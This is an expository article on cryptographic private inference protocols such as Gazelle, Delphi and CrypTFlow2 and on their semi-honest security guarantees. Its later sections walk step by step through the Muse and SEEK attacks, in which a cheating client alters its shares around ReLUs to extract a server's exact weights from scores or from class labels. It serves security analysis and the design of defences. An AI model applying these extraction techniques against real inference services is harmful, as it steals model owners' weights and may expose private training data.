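# Malicious clients and servers in private neural network inference

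## How private inference works and what semi-honest security promises

Private inference lets a client run a server's trained neural network on an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, without the server learning the input or the client learning the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The two exchange encrypted or randomised messages, and at the end the client has the network's output.

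*Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that trains a network on retinal images to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and wants to sell its use. Publishing the model would leave the hospital with nothing to sell, and the weights might reveal something about the patients whose images were used in training. The hospital could instead run a web service to which people upload their scans, but users may well object, and the hospital may prefer not to hold the scans in case of a data breach. Private inference is meant to avoid both problems.

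These protocols have become much faster. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, CryptoNets, an early system that worked entirely on encrypted data, took 297.5 seconds from end to end, and Gazelle took 30 milliseconds. Two years later, *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) took under a minute to run a network that sorts full-size colour photographs into a thousand categories.

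The security proofs for most of the fast protocols cover only a semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) party, which follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. The proofs don't cover a client that departs from the protocol, and Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed in *Muse* (2021) that such a client can recover the server's weights.

### Shares, encryption, transfers and circuits

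Additive shares are the simplest ingredient. Take whole numbers modulo 100, so that counting wraps round from 99 to 0. To share the secret 7, pick a random number, say 62, for the server, and give the client 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps to 7. Neither number alone carries any information about the secret: a client holding 45 would hold the same number if the secret were 55 and the server's share were 10. (Real systems use a much larger modulus, typically 2 to the power 32, and let the upper half of the range stand for negative numbers.)

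The parties can do some arithmetic on shares without talking to each other. If both double their shares, they hold 24 and 90, which sum to 14 modulo 100, twice the secret. But the same property lets one party change the secret alone. If the client adds 10 to its share of 45, the secret changes from 7 to 17, while the server's share is still 62.

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows arithmetic on ciphertexts. One party encrypts a number under its own key and sends the ciphertext. The other party, without the key, turns it into a ciphertext of some function of that number and sends it back, and only the key holder can read the result. Protocols like Gazelle need just two operations, adding encrypted numbers and multiplying an encrypted number by one that the computing party knows. These are enough to get from an encryption of *x* to an encryption of 3*x* + 17. Each ciphertext also contains a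 little random noise, which grows with every operation, and past a threshold decryption gives a wrong answer. Bootstrapping resets the noise, but *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, reports that it adds significant performance overhead.

In oblivious transfer (OT), a sender holds two messages and a receiver holds one bit. The receiver gets the message selected by its bit and learns nothing about the other. The sender learns nothing, including which message the receiver got. OT requires slow public-key cryptography, but OT extension uses a small fixed number of these transfers to produce as many as a protocol needs, with only fast operations for the rest.

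A garbled circuit (GC) lets two parties compute any function that they can write as a circuit of logic gates. One party, the garbler, picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts each gate's truth table so that one label from each input wire unlocks exactly one label on the output wire. The garbler sends the other party, the evaluator, the encrypted circuit and the labels for the garbler's own input bits. For each of the evaluator's input bits, the two run OT, in which the garbler offers both labels for the wire and the evaluator takes one without revealing which. The evaluator then works through the gates in order and obtains the output labels, but it does not know which bits they stand for unless the garbler tells it.

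These tools can be combined because they suit different layers of a neural network. A network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by weights and add up the products, with non-linear layers, which apply a simple function to each number. That function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Juvekar and colleagues point out that the work in a linear layer grows with the square of the input size, so garbled circuits for it would be enormous, but HE handles it well because it consists only of additions and multiplications by known weights. A ReLU layer needs a circuit that grows only in proportion to the input. CryptoNets used only HE, so it could not compute ReLU and had to use networks retrained with squaring instead. A hybrid protocol computes linear layers with HE and non-linear layers with garbled circuits or OT, and passes additive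 shares between them.

### One inference in Delphi

Delphi (Mishra, Lehmkuhl et al., 2020), a protocol built at UC Berkeley, is a good one to follow message by message because several of the later defences start from it. Its main idea is to do the computationally heavy HE work in a preprocessing phase, which is possible because that work does not depend on the client's input. This leaves only light computation for the online phase, which begins when the client has something to classify.

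The message flow below comes from the conference slides on Delphi by Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020). The numbers are added for illustration and assume a linear layer with a single weight of 3, an input of 5, and arithmetic modulo 100.

In the preprocessing phase:

1. The client picks a random mask *r* = 40, encrypts it under its own key and sends the ciphertext.
2. The server picks a random number *s* = 17. Working on the ciphertext, it computes 3 × 40 + 17 = 137, which wraps to 37, and returns the encrypted result.
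3. The client decrypts it and holds *y* = 37. Because the random *s* covers the product, 37 carries no information about the weight.
4. The server garbles a circuit for the ReLU that follows. The circuit takes *y* and a fresh mask *r*₂ from the client and a number *z* from the server, computes *z* − *y*, applies ReLU and adds *r*₂.
5. The client picks *r*₂ = 70 and obtains, by OT, the labels for *y* = 37 and *r*₂ = 70.

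The parties repeat this for every layer, using *r*₂ as the next layer's *r*. The server is always the garbler and the client is always the evaluator.

In the online phase:

1. The client sends *x* + *r* = 45. The server cannot recover the 5, since it does not know the mask.
2. The server applies its layer to that number in the clear: 3 × 45 + 17 = 152, which wraps to *z* = 52. This is ordinary arithmetic, so it can run on a graphics processor.
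3. The server sends the labels for 52. The client evaluates the circuit, which computes 52 − 37 = 15 (the correct value of 3 × 5), leaves it at 15 because it is positive, and adds 70.
4. The result, 85, comes out as labels that only the server can decode. The client passes them over, and the server now holds 85 for the next layer, just as it held 45 for this one.

In step 4, the encoding must keep the client from reading 85, because the client could otherwise subtract its own mask and learn what the first layer produced. No ReLU follows the last linear layer, so the server sends its number *z* directly, and the client subtracts its *y* to get the logits, which are the model's raw output scores, one per class.

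At each point the two parties hold additive shares of a value. In this notation the client's share is the negative of the number it stores, so the shared value is the server's number minus the client's:

| Point in the protocol | Client's number | Server's number | Shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the linear layer | *r* = 40 | *x* + *r* = 45 | 5 |
| After the linear layer | *y* = 37 | *z* = 52 | 15 |
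| After the ReLU | *r*₂ = 70 | 85 | 15 |

Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that Gazelle needs about 600 megabytes of communication and 82 seconds per inference on ResNet-32, an image classifier with 32 layers. Delphi moves the HE work into preprocessing, which reduces the online phase to about 350 megabytes and 13 seconds. It can improve on this by replacing some of a network's ReLUs with squaring, which needs no garbled circuit. An automated search selects which ReLUs to replace in a given network, and the most efficient network it found lost less than 2% in accuracy.

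### What the server takes on trust

In Delphi, the client sends four kinds of message: the encrypted masks, its choices in the oblivious transfers, the masked input and the encoded outputs of the circuits. Security against a malicious client depends on which of these it can falsify.

Changing the masked input is harmless. A client that sends 46 instead of 45 has only changed its input from 5 to 6, which it is free to do. The encoded outputs are also safe. The client holds one label per wire and cannot produce the labels for a different result, so once the circuit's inputs are fixed, it must either return the true output or send something the server cannot decode. For this reason, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues say in their slides on *Muse* that garbled circuits inherently protect the online phase against a malicious client.

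A client can cheat in the oblivious transfers of the preprocessing phase. It should enter the *y* it decrypted, which is 37. If it enters 27, the circuit computes 52 − 27 = 25 instead of 15, and the client has added 10 to a value inside the network. The client can also enter 71 for the new mask after encrypting 70 for the next layer. The server then ends up with 86, and the next layer in effect works on 16 instead of 15. The server has nothing to compare either entry with, because oblivious transfer hides the receiver's choice from the sender. The server also has no proof that the encrypted masks are well-formed ciphertexts.

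In Gazelle the client gets the same two openings at slightly different moments. The client encrypts its actual input, the server applies the layer to the ciphertext online and masks the result, and the client decrypts its share and enters it into the garbled circuit. After the ReLU, the client encrypts its new share and sends it back, and the server adds its own share to recover an encryption of the full value. (Each layer begins with a fresh encryption, so noise doesn't build up across layers and Gazelle needs no bootstrapping.) The client can alter its share on the way into the circuit and again on the way out. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes this for hybrid protocols in general, where a client can shift every input and output of a non-linear layer by any amount, and the security of the encryption keeps the server from noticing. The client doesn't know the values it is shifting, but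 it can work out the weights from how the shifts change the final output.

### The same structure in other protocols

Srinivasan and colleagues list Delphi, Gazelle, MiniONN, SecureML, EzPC and CrypTFlow2 as protocols in which the parties interact once per layer, hold additive shares of the layer's output after each interaction, and finish with the server revealing its last share. The protocols differ in the cryptographic tools they use. MiniONN, for example, uses HE only beforehand, to prepare random numbers that later let the parties multiply shared values efficiently, and it evaluates ReLUs with garbled circuits.

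CrypTFlow2 can use either homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer for its linear layers, and it uses no garbled circuits. It finds the sign of a shared number from the leading bits of the two shares and the carry from adding the remaining bits. The parties compute the carry by comparing a number that one knows with a number that the other knows, using a series of oblivious transfers that leaves each party with a share of the result. For a 32-bit ReLU, Rathee and colleagues count 3,298 bits of communication, compared with 32,256 for a garbled circuit, but the protocol takes seven rounds of messages instead of two. Each party still supplies its own share, and the protocol doesn't check that it is the share the previous layer produced.

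Cheetah (2022) is a faster protocol that follows the same plan, using HE for the linear layers, OT for the rest and additive shares in between. The interactive protocols for two-party secure inference all use additive shares. *Efficient ML Models for Practical Secure Inference* (2022) says this of all work in the area, but CryptoNets is an exception. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the plan to transformers, the networks behind language models. Every intermediate value in its protocol is either a ciphertext under the client's key or a pair of additive shares, and its proof also assumes semi-honest parties.

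### Security as comparison with a trusted party

Cryptographers define what such a protocol should achieve by imagining an ideal world with a third party whom everyone trusts. The client gives this party the input *x*, the server gives it the weights *w*, and it computes the model's output and returns it only to the client. Neither side sees any other message, so each can learn only what it can infer from its own input and any output it receives.

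In the real protocol, the two parties exchange messages without a trusted party. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary that controls one of the parties, there is a program called a simulator that can produce a run no efficient observer can tell from a real one. The simulator is given only what the controlled party would see in the ideal world. If such a simulator exists, the real messages reveal nothing useful beyond the controlled party's input and output, because they could have been made up without the other party's secret.

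Simulating what a semi-honest party sees in Delphi is mostly easy. The server sees encryptions of random masks, which the simulator can replace with encryptions of zero because the two look the same without the key. The server also sees *x* + *r*, which the simulator can replace with a random number. On the client's side, the decrypted *y* contains the server's random *s*, so the simulator can again use a random number, and it can use standard methods to fake a garbled circuit that opens to a given output. Only the server's last message needs care, since it has to be consistent with the true result, which the simulator has because the trusted party gives it to the client. Zhu and colleagues prove their protocol secure in the same way, replacing the real transcript of each block with a simulated one, one block at a time, and showing that no single replacement is noticeable.

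The definition permits some leakage. The client may learn anything it can infer from the outputs alone, because it could infer the same from the trusted party's outputs. A client that sends thousands of ordinary queries and trains its own model on the answers therefore does not violate the definition. Protocols usually reveal the shape of the network as well. Gazelle hides the weights, the filter sizes and which linear layers are convolutions, but it reveals the number of layers and the size of each. EncFormer assumes that both parties know the whole architecture.

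### Parties that depart from the protocol

A semi-honest proof assumes that the party controlled by the adversary follows the protocol. In Delphi, the simulator for the client relies on this assumption at every ReLU, where the *y* that the client enters into the circuit must be the *y* it decrypted. If the client enters a different value, the proof is still correct but no longer applies.

A semi-honest proof does not cover deviation, meaning a message that the protocol does not prescribe, and there is no obvious way to extend the proof to cover it. In the ideal world, the client can only choose its input. It cannot ask the trusted party to run the model with 10 added to one number in the third layer. A client that makes this change in the real protocol may get an output that no choice of *x* would produce in the ideal world, so there may be no input that a simulator could send to the trusted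 party to reproduce it. It therefore makes sense to distinguish deviation from a strange but permitted input, which the proof does cover.

Some deviations that the security proof does not cover still gain the client nothing, such as tampering with the encoded outputs in Delphi. Finding out which ones help the client requires examining the protocol.

The stronger definition, malicious security, allows a party to send any message at any point and requires a simulator for every such party. The simulator must work out which input the party's messages amount to, pass that input to the trusted party, and build a convincing run of the protocol from the reply. If it can always do this, a cheating client gains nothing beyond what it could get by choosing an input and reading the output. The definition does not prevent a cheating server from supplying a worse model than it advertised, because the weights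 are the server's own input.

Full malicious security protects against a malicious client or a malicious server. Lehmkuhl and colleagues proposed an intermediate model, client-malicious security, which protects against a malicious client but assumes a semi-honest server. They argued that clients are many, have varying incentives and can behave arbitrarily. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) uses the same model. The client may deviate from the protocol in any way, the server follows it but may study the data it handles, and both know the network's architecture. This model is more efficient than full malicious security because only the client's messages need checking. Mann and colleagues found in their survey that the weaker semi-honest model was dominant, and Fang and colleagues still report that the vast majority of protocols assume it.

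No two-party protocol can force a party to keep sending messages, so malicious security is usually defined as security with abort, in which the malicious party may tell the trusted party to stop before the honest party gets its result. In practice, an honest server that detects a bad message ends the run. Mann and colleagues list two stronger guarantees. Fairness means that either everyone gets the output or nobody does, and guaranteed output delivery means that honest parties always get the correct result. The systems they name as achieving one or the other, such as SWIFT and Trident, spread the computation over three or four parties and tolerate at most one corrupt party.

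In private inference the server expects no output, so a client that quits the protocol early mostly just loses its own result. An abort by the server can leak information, because the client sees the abort and, if the decision to abort depends on a secret value, learns something about that value.

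## How a cheating client recovers weights from returned scores

Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed in *Muse* that a client of Delphi or a similar hybrid protocol can recover the network's weights by shifting the values that enter and leave the ReLUs, as long as the server returns logits.

ReLU layers normally make it hard to recover weights from scores. A network with only linear layers multiplies its input by one table of weights after another, which has the same effect as multiplying by a single table. A client could work out that table by sending a few inputs and solving linear equations. A ReLU layer replaces each negative value with zero before passing it on, so the client cannot tell from the scores whether the value was −1 or −100.

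### Cancelling a ReLU

The client can bypass the ReLU by adding a large number to its share beforehand and subtracting the same number from its share afterwards. Suppose a hidden value is −1 and the client shifts it by 10. In an honest run, the ReLU would turn −1 into 0. With the shift, the ReLU receives 9 and returns it unchanged because it is positive. The client then subtracts 10, so the next layer receives −1. In general, ReLU(*v* + *s*) − *s* = *v* whenever *v* + *s* is not negative. Lehmkuhl and colleagues describe this in their slides as removing the non-linearity from the network.

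In Delphi the client makes both changes during preprocessing, when it picks its circuit labels by oblivious transfer. Suppose it has already encrypted 70 as its mask for the next layer. It then enters *y* − 10 instead of its share *y*, and 60 instead of 70. The circuit subtracts the client's share from the server's number, so the hidden −1 becomes 9. The ReLU leaves it at 9, the circuit adds 60, and the server receives 69. The next layer therefore works on 69 − 70 = −1. In an honest run the server would have received 70, and the layer would have worked on 0. The server expects a random-looking number, so 69 does not look wrong.

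Some protocols let the client make the second change later. *Muse* builds on Delphi, but *Tabula* (2022), which proposes a way to compute activation functions more efficiently, describes a variant in which each party holds a share of the result after the ReLU. Before every linear layer, the client adds its mask to its share and sends the sum to the server. A cheating client subtracts 10 from the sum before sending it.

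The shift has to be large enough to bring every hidden value to zero or above, but not so large that any of them wrap round into the negative range. In arithmetic modulo 100, where 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers, a shift of 10 works for hidden values from −10 to 39. A shift of 45 would turn a hidden 8 into 53, which the circuit would treat as negative and replace with zero. The client does not know the hidden values, but it can usually keep them small by sending small inputs. A 32-bit modulus also leaves far more room than the modulus of 100 used here.

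The client can also use a large negative shift. Chen and Fan note that this forces the output of a ReLU to zero, and that the client can then add any value it wants. It can therefore replace the output of part of the network with a value it chooses.

### Six weights in six queries

A tiny network shows how these moves combine. It has two inputs, two hidden units called A and B, one output score, and no biases (constants that a layer adds to its results). The first-layer weights are [[2, −1], [1, 3]], so A receives 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and B receives *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. Each unit applies a ReLU to what it receives. The second-layer weights are [1, −2], so the score is A's output minus twice B's output.

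On the input (0, 1), A receives −1 and B receives 3. An honest run turns the −1 into 0, so the score is 0 − 2 × 3 = −6. If the client shifts both units by 10 and removes the shift afterwards, the score is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7.

Cancelling the ReLUs is not enough to find the weights. With both cancelled, the input (1, 0) returns 0 and the input (0, 1) returns −7. Because the network is now linear, other inputs give the client no further information. Many networks would return these same scores, including one in which A receives −7*x*₂ and B has no effect on the score.

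The client recovers the weights one layer at a time, starting with the second. It silences both hidden units, A and B, with a shift of −10 and inserts a 1 at A, so the score is the weight from A to the output. Inserting the 1 at B instead gives the other weight. For the first layer, the client sends a single 1 to one input at a time. It silences one hidden unit and cancels the ReLU of the other, whose value then passes through unchanged. Because the input is 1, this value is the first-layer weight. The score is the value multiplied by a second-layer weight the client already knows, so dividing the score by the known weight gives the first-layer weight.

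| Query | Input | At unit A | At unit B | Score | Weight recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | silence, insert 1 | silence | 1 | A to output: 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | silence | silence, insert 1 | −2 | B to output: −2 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | pass | silence | 2 | *x*₁ to A: 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | silence | pass | −2 | *x*₁ to B: −2 ÷ −2 = 1 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | pass | silence | −1 | *x*₂ to A: −1 ÷ 1 = −1 |
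| 6 | (0, 1) | silence | pass | −6 | *x*₂ to B: −6 ÷ −2 = 3 |

The client has now recovered six weights with six queries. It can recover the weights of a deeper network the same way, working from the last layer back to the first. To read each layer, it inserts values just before that layer and cancels every ReLU after it. Recovering the biases takes a few more queries. For instance, if the client silences the hidden layer and inserts nothing, the score is the bias of the last layer.

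The division fails if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero. If the network returns several scores, the client can try the unit's weights to the other scores. If all of the unit's outgoing weights are zero, the unit doesn't affect any score, and the client doesn't need its incoming weights.

The client also recovers the server's actual weights, which an ordinary customer of a prediction service could not do even with unlimited queries. Suppose the server doubled the weights into A, to 4 and −2, and halved the weight out of A, to 0.5. Every honest query would return the same score as before, because doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output, and the halved weight cancels that. An honest customer can therefore determine the weights only up to such rescalings and the order of the hidden units. The cheating client would notice the change, because query 1 would return 0.5 instead of 1. Chen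 and Fan call the best possible result against an unencrypted service "functionally equivalent extraction" and reserve "exact extraction" for attacks like this one.

This matters less to someone who only wants to run a copy of the model, because a functionally equivalent copy gives the same answers.

### Fewer queries when there are more scores

Each query in the example returned one number, so the client needed six queries to solve for six unknowns. A classifier with many classes returns one score per class, so the client learns more from each query.

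Suppose the example network had a second output, A + B, giving it eight weights in total. A cheating client could recover all of them in four queries. Inserting a 1 at A returns both of A's outgoing weights, and inserting a 1 at B returns both of B's. The client then sends the input (1, 0) and passes both hidden units' values through unchanged. The scores are 0 and 3, so A − 2B = 0 and A + B = 3, which gives A = 2 and B = 1. These are the weights from the first input. Sending (0, 1) in the same way returns −7 and 2, which gives the second input's weights, A = −1 and B = 3.

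The same reasoning applies to a layer of any size. Suppose the layer has *n* inputs and *h* outputs, and therefore *n* × *h* weights, and the service returns *c* scores.

- If it is the last layer, *h* equals *c*. Inserting a 1 at one input reveals all *c* weights that leave it, so the layer takes *n* queries.
- If it is an earlier layer, the client activates one input and passes *c* of the *h* outputs at a time. It gets *c* equations in *c* unknowns. Covering all the outputs takes *h*/*c* queries per input, and the whole layer takes *n* × *h*/*c*.

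In both cases, the number of queries is the number of weights divided by *c*. Across all layers, a network with *P* parameters therefore takes about *P*/*c* queries, with some rounding up where the numbers don't divide evenly. Chen and Fan list the same number of model calls for the *Muse* attack, the number of parameters divided by the number of classes.

This works only if the *c* equations are independent. If the added output had weights 2 and −4, its score would always be double the original score. The client would learn nothing new from it and would have to go back to reading one hidden unit at a time.

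ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 11.7 million parameters and sorts photographs into a thousand categories, so the formula gives about 11,700 queries. CrypTFlow2 took roughly a minute per query on networks for this task. At that speed, a client sending queries one after another would need about eight days. This estimate assumes exact arithmetic, which would be hard to maintain in a network this deep.

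### The published measurements

Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared their attack with the best black-box extraction method of the time, in which the client sends only permitted inputs and looks for the points where a ReLU switches on or off. Their attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries according to the abstract of *Muse*, or 24 to 312 times fewer according to their slides.

Most of this range comes from the black-box results. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used about 65,500 queries on a single-output network with 210 parameters, or 312 per parameter, and about 602,000 on one with 25,120 parameters, or 24 per parameter. The shift attack needs one query per parameter when there is one output, so the formula predicts that it uses 312 and 24 times fewer queries. The abstract's figure of 22 makes only a small difference, since it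 would mean about 27,000 queries on the larger network instead of 25,000.

The shift attack therefore cuts the number of queries by the largest factor on the smallest networks. The biggest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted had about 100,000 parameters and took around three million queries. The shift attack would need about a thirtieth as many.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues also claim in the slides that their attack recovers the weights perfectly, while the black-box attack only approximates them. The difference probably matters little to a thief, because the black-box attack extracted the 100,000-parameter network with an error of about 2⁻²⁵, or 0.00000003, which is far more precision than a copied classifier needs.

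Depth is a bigger advantage, but the published figures for it conflict. According to the slides, the attack worked on networks 100 times deeper than the black-box attack had reached, with 60 times the parameters. Chen and Fan list a maximum depth of 10 layers for *Muse* and 4 for Carlini and colleagues, a factor of 2.5. A hundredfold increase over 4 layers would be 400, and no ordinary way of counting layers reconciles that with 10. Of the two sources, only Chen and Fan give specific layer counts, so 10 is the safer figure, although they had some reason to stress the limits of the *Muse* attack because their own has no depth limit. The abstract of *Muse* claims only "much deeper networks", which fits either figure.

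Lehmkuhl and colleagues released their code, which they describe as an academic prototype. The attack is in Python scripts, separate from the Rust code that runs the cryptographic protocols. This suggests that the experiments applied the shifts to an ordinary copy of a network instead of sending falsified messages through a full protocol run. The query counts would be the same either way, but the rounding might differ.

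### Why errors grow with depth

In exact arithmetic, the attack would work at any depth. But real protocols store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of binary places. Multiplying two such numbers doubles the number of places, so the protocol has to drop the lowest ones at some point, which introduces a small error each time.

Suppose the client sees scores rounded to two decimals, and the weight from a hidden unit to the output is 0.05. If the client inserts a 1 as the unit's value, it gets back 0.05 and learns only that the weight lies between 0.045 and 0.055. If it then passes the unit's own value, which is 3, it gets back 0.15. Because both the score and the weight are rounded, the client can only work out that the value is between about 2.6 and 3.4.

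The client can measure the weight more precisely by inserting 1,000 instead of 1. The score is then 50.00, so the client knows the weight to within 0.000005. It can scale up its inputs in the same way. The scaled values and the shifts must still fit together in the protocol's number range, which limits how much the client can scale.

Depth makes the problem worse because a value in an early layer reaches the client only after every later layer has multiplied it. If each of ten layers halves the signal, it arrives about a thousand times weaker, while the rounding error in the final score stays the same size. The client also has to undo those ten layers using weights it recovered earlier, so errors in those weights carry over. Errors of 1% per layer, all in the same direction, would compound to about 10% after ten layers. Solving for many hidden values at once can add more error. Two scores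 that depend on the hidden units in nearly the same way give nearly the same equation, so small errors in the scores become large errors in the solution.

The claim of perfect recovery on moderately deep networks is consistent with this because the server stores its weights with a fixed number of binary places. If the client's estimate is off by less than half the gap between adjacent permitted values, rounding it to the nearest one gives the exact weight and removes the error before it can affect the next layer. If the estimate is off by more than that, the client rounds to the wrong value and carries the mistake back through the network. Chen and Fan avoid this problem by recovering each layer independently, which requires many more queries.

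### What the attack depends on

The attack requires the client to hold shares that it can alter between layers. Chen and Fan point out that the client can't do this in a protocol with a constant number of rounds, whether the server evaluates the whole network under homomorphic encryption with bootstrapping or the parties put it all into a garbled circuit. *RobPI* (2026) also lists resistance to layer-by-layer extraction as an advantage of fully encrypted inference, and adds that the client need not stay online during the computation.

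These designs are slower, and according to Chen and Fan, homomorphic encryption without bootstrapping can't handle networks of more than three or four layers. New work therefore still builds on the hybrid plan. *OptiPrime* (2026), which speeds up private inference by designing the protocol and hardware together, still assumes both parties follow the protocol.

The client also needs to know the network's architecture, including how many layers there are and which shares belong to which hidden units. This is rarely an obstacle. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) assumes that even a malicious client knows the architecture, and *OptiPrime* treats it as public. Gazelle hides a little more, including which linear layers are convolutions (layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image). A client that did not know this could treat the layer as one with a separate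 weight for every pair of input and output. It would need many more queries, but the repeated weights would soon reveal that the layer is a convolution.

The attack depends most heavily on the logits, the model's raw scores for each class. In Delphi the client gets them by default, because it can compute every score from the server's last message. Returning probabilities instead would hardly protect the weights. With the usual conversion, the client can still recover the differences between scores, so it loses only one number per query, and Chen and Fan treat the two kinds of output as equivalent. A service that returns only the winning class reveals much less. With a thousand classes, the label carries at most about ten bits, and the client no longer has equations it can solve directly for the weights.

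## How a cheating client recovers weights from class labels alone

Chen and Fan designed SEEK (Safe-Error Extraction attack) for services that return only the winning class, which leaves the client no scores to put into equations. The client still shifts its shares before and after each ReLU, but uses the label only to check whether a shift changed anything.

A service that returns only labels needs one more joint protocol at the end. The client and server each enter their shares of the final scores, and the client learns which class scored highest. Because the client enters its own shares, it can shift the final scores too, and SEEK relies on this.

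### Finding a tie

A small change to one hidden value rarely changes the label, because the top class usually scores well above the others. The client therefore first finds a point where two classes tie for the highest score, since even a tiny change there can change the label.

This example reuses the network with two hidden units and first-layer weights [[2, −1], [1, 3]], and gives units A and B biases of −2 and 1. A receives 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 2 and B receives *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 1. The network now chooses between two classes. The score for class 1 is A's output minus twice B's output, and the score for class 2 is B's output minus A's output.

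On the input (0, 1), A receives −3 and B receives 4. The ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the scores are −8 and 4 and the label is class 2. The client searches for the amount it must add to class 1's score to make the two scores equal. Adding 16 changes the label to class 1, so the answer lies between 0 and 16. Adding 8 leaves the label at class 2, so the answer lies between 8 and 16. The next midpoint is 12, which brings both scores to 4. The client would not normally hit the tie exactly, so it keeps halving the interval until it is small enough.

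When the model has a thousand classes, the client in Chen and Fan's algorithm picks two random sets of shifts that produce different labels when applied to one layer, and searches between them in the same way. If a midpoint produces a third label, the client continues searching between that midpoint and the first set.

To check that a tie holds, the client adds a small amount, say 0.1, to class 1's score and expects the label to be class 1. It then does the same for class 2. If either label is wrong, the scores are no longer tied. A check takes at most two queries.

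### Reading a hidden value

The client keeps the 12 in place and tests one hidden value at a time. It first finds the value's sign by lowering the value by 1 before the ReLU. If the value is negative, the ReLU returns 0 either way and the scores stay tied, as when A goes from −3 to −4. If the value is positive, the ReLU's output falls and the tie breaks. For example, lowering B from 4 to 3 changes the scores to 6 and 3.

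If the ReLU's input is negative, the client next raises it and leaves the output alone. This has no effect until the input rises above zero. If the input is positive, the client lowers it and raises the output by the same amount. The two shifts cancel as long as the lowered input is not negative.

| Hidden value | Shift before the ReLU | Shift after the ReLU | Resulting output | Scores | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
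| A = −3 | +2 | none | 0 | 4 and 4 | survives |
| A = −3 | +5 | none | 2 | 6 and 2 | breaks |
| B = 4 | −3 | +3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 and 4 | survives |
| B = 4 | −6 | +6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 and 6 | breaks |

The client then searches, again by halving, for the largest shift that keeps the tie. That shift is 3 for A and 4 for B, so A's value is −3 and B's is 4.

This works only if the hidden value affects the two tied scores differently. If class 2's score were A plus B instead of B minus A, raising A would add the same amount to both scores, and they would stay tied after any shift. Chen and Fan describe such cases as rare, and the client can handle them by repeating the test from a different tie.

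Some layers apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, before the ReLU. In these layers, the client pushes the neighbours far below zero so that max-pooling keeps the target value. The attack also works on other activation functions made of straight segments, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. Chen and Fan argue that it also works on swish, a smooth function that is close to linear over part of its range, if the client first moves the value into that part.

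### From hidden values to weights

The client gets the biases by making a layer's input zero. On the input (0, 0), it finds a new tie and reads −2 at A and 1 at B, which are the two biases. Earlier, on (0, 1), it read −3 and 4. Subtracting the biases and dividing by the input of 1 gives the weights from *x*₂, which are −1 and 3. The input (1, 0) gives the weights from *x*₁ in the same way.

For a layer deep inside the network, the client forces the ReLUs just before that layer to output zero and inserts the numbers it wants, as in the attack on scores. The client doesn't need to know anything about the earlier layers.

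Recovering weights takes less work and is more accurate in convolutional layers. These layers apply the same weight at many positions, so the client can space out the values it inserts to make one weight appear in many places at once. Shifting all those places together has a larger effect on the final scores. The client can also reuse ties, so in a layer with 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, one tie is enough to read all 576 weights applied to an input channel.

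No ReLU follows the last linear layer, so the client can recover only differences between that layer's weights. Suppose the client silences both hidden units and inserts a 1 at B. Ignoring the biases, the scores tie when it adds 3 to class 1's score, so class 2's weight from B is 3 higher than class 1's. The true weights are −2 and 1, but 0 and 3 would fit equally well. Chen and Fan classify SEEK as exact extraction, which slightly overstates what it recovers from this layer. However, the missing constants never affect a label, so a copy without them classifies every input as the original does.

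### Safe errors in smart cards

The idea comes from attacks on smart cards and similar devices. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, described how an attacker can briefly disturb a device and learn bits of its secret key just from whether the answer is still correct. Checking the answer before releasing it doesn't help, because the attacker can infer from a withheld answer that it was wrong.

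*The Montgomery Powering Ladder* (Joye and Yen, 2003) describes such an attack on a common way of computing with a secret key. The device goes through the key bit by bit, squaring a number for every bit and multiplying it by another number only when the bit is 1. An attacker who measures power consumption could see which bits trigger a multiplication, so some designs always multiply and discard the result when the bit is 0. An attacker can still learn a bit by disturbing the chip during its multiplication. If the final answer is still correct, the device discarded the result of that multiplication, so the bit is 0. Otherwise the bit is 1.

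*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, a 2020 survey, describes a variant closer to SEEK, in which the attacker forces an intermediate value to a chosen number and checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the chosen number matches the secret one.

In SEEK, the shift corresponds to the fault, and a surviving tie corresponds to a correct answer. The client needs no physical access to the server because the protocol already gives it a share of every hidden value.

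### Why depth matters less

The attack on returned scores has to undo every later layer using weights it recovered earlier, so errors build up. In SEEK, the client only tests whether the later layers still receive the same numbers. If the shifts cancel, those numbers stay the same and the tie survives however many layers follow. The client doesn't have to work backwards through those layers, so an error in one layer's weights does not affect the calculation for another, and several clients could extract different layers at the same time.

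Some error remains because the hidden value changes only slightly just past the point where the shifts stop cancelling, and the later layers may shrink that change until it no longer breaks the tie. The client then slightly overestimates the size of the hidden value, which could become a problem in a very deep network. Chen and Fan list SEEK's maximum depth as unlimited, but that claim rests on the argument above, and the network they tested has 18 layers.

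### The ResNet-18 experiment

That network was ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Chen and Fan needed an average of 45.8 model calls per parameter, enough for about 23 tie checks of two queries each. The average relative error was 4.35 × 10⁻⁵ for weights and 6.68 × 10⁻⁶ for biases. A weight of 0.05 would typically be off by about 0.000002, which is unlikely to matter to someone using the copy.

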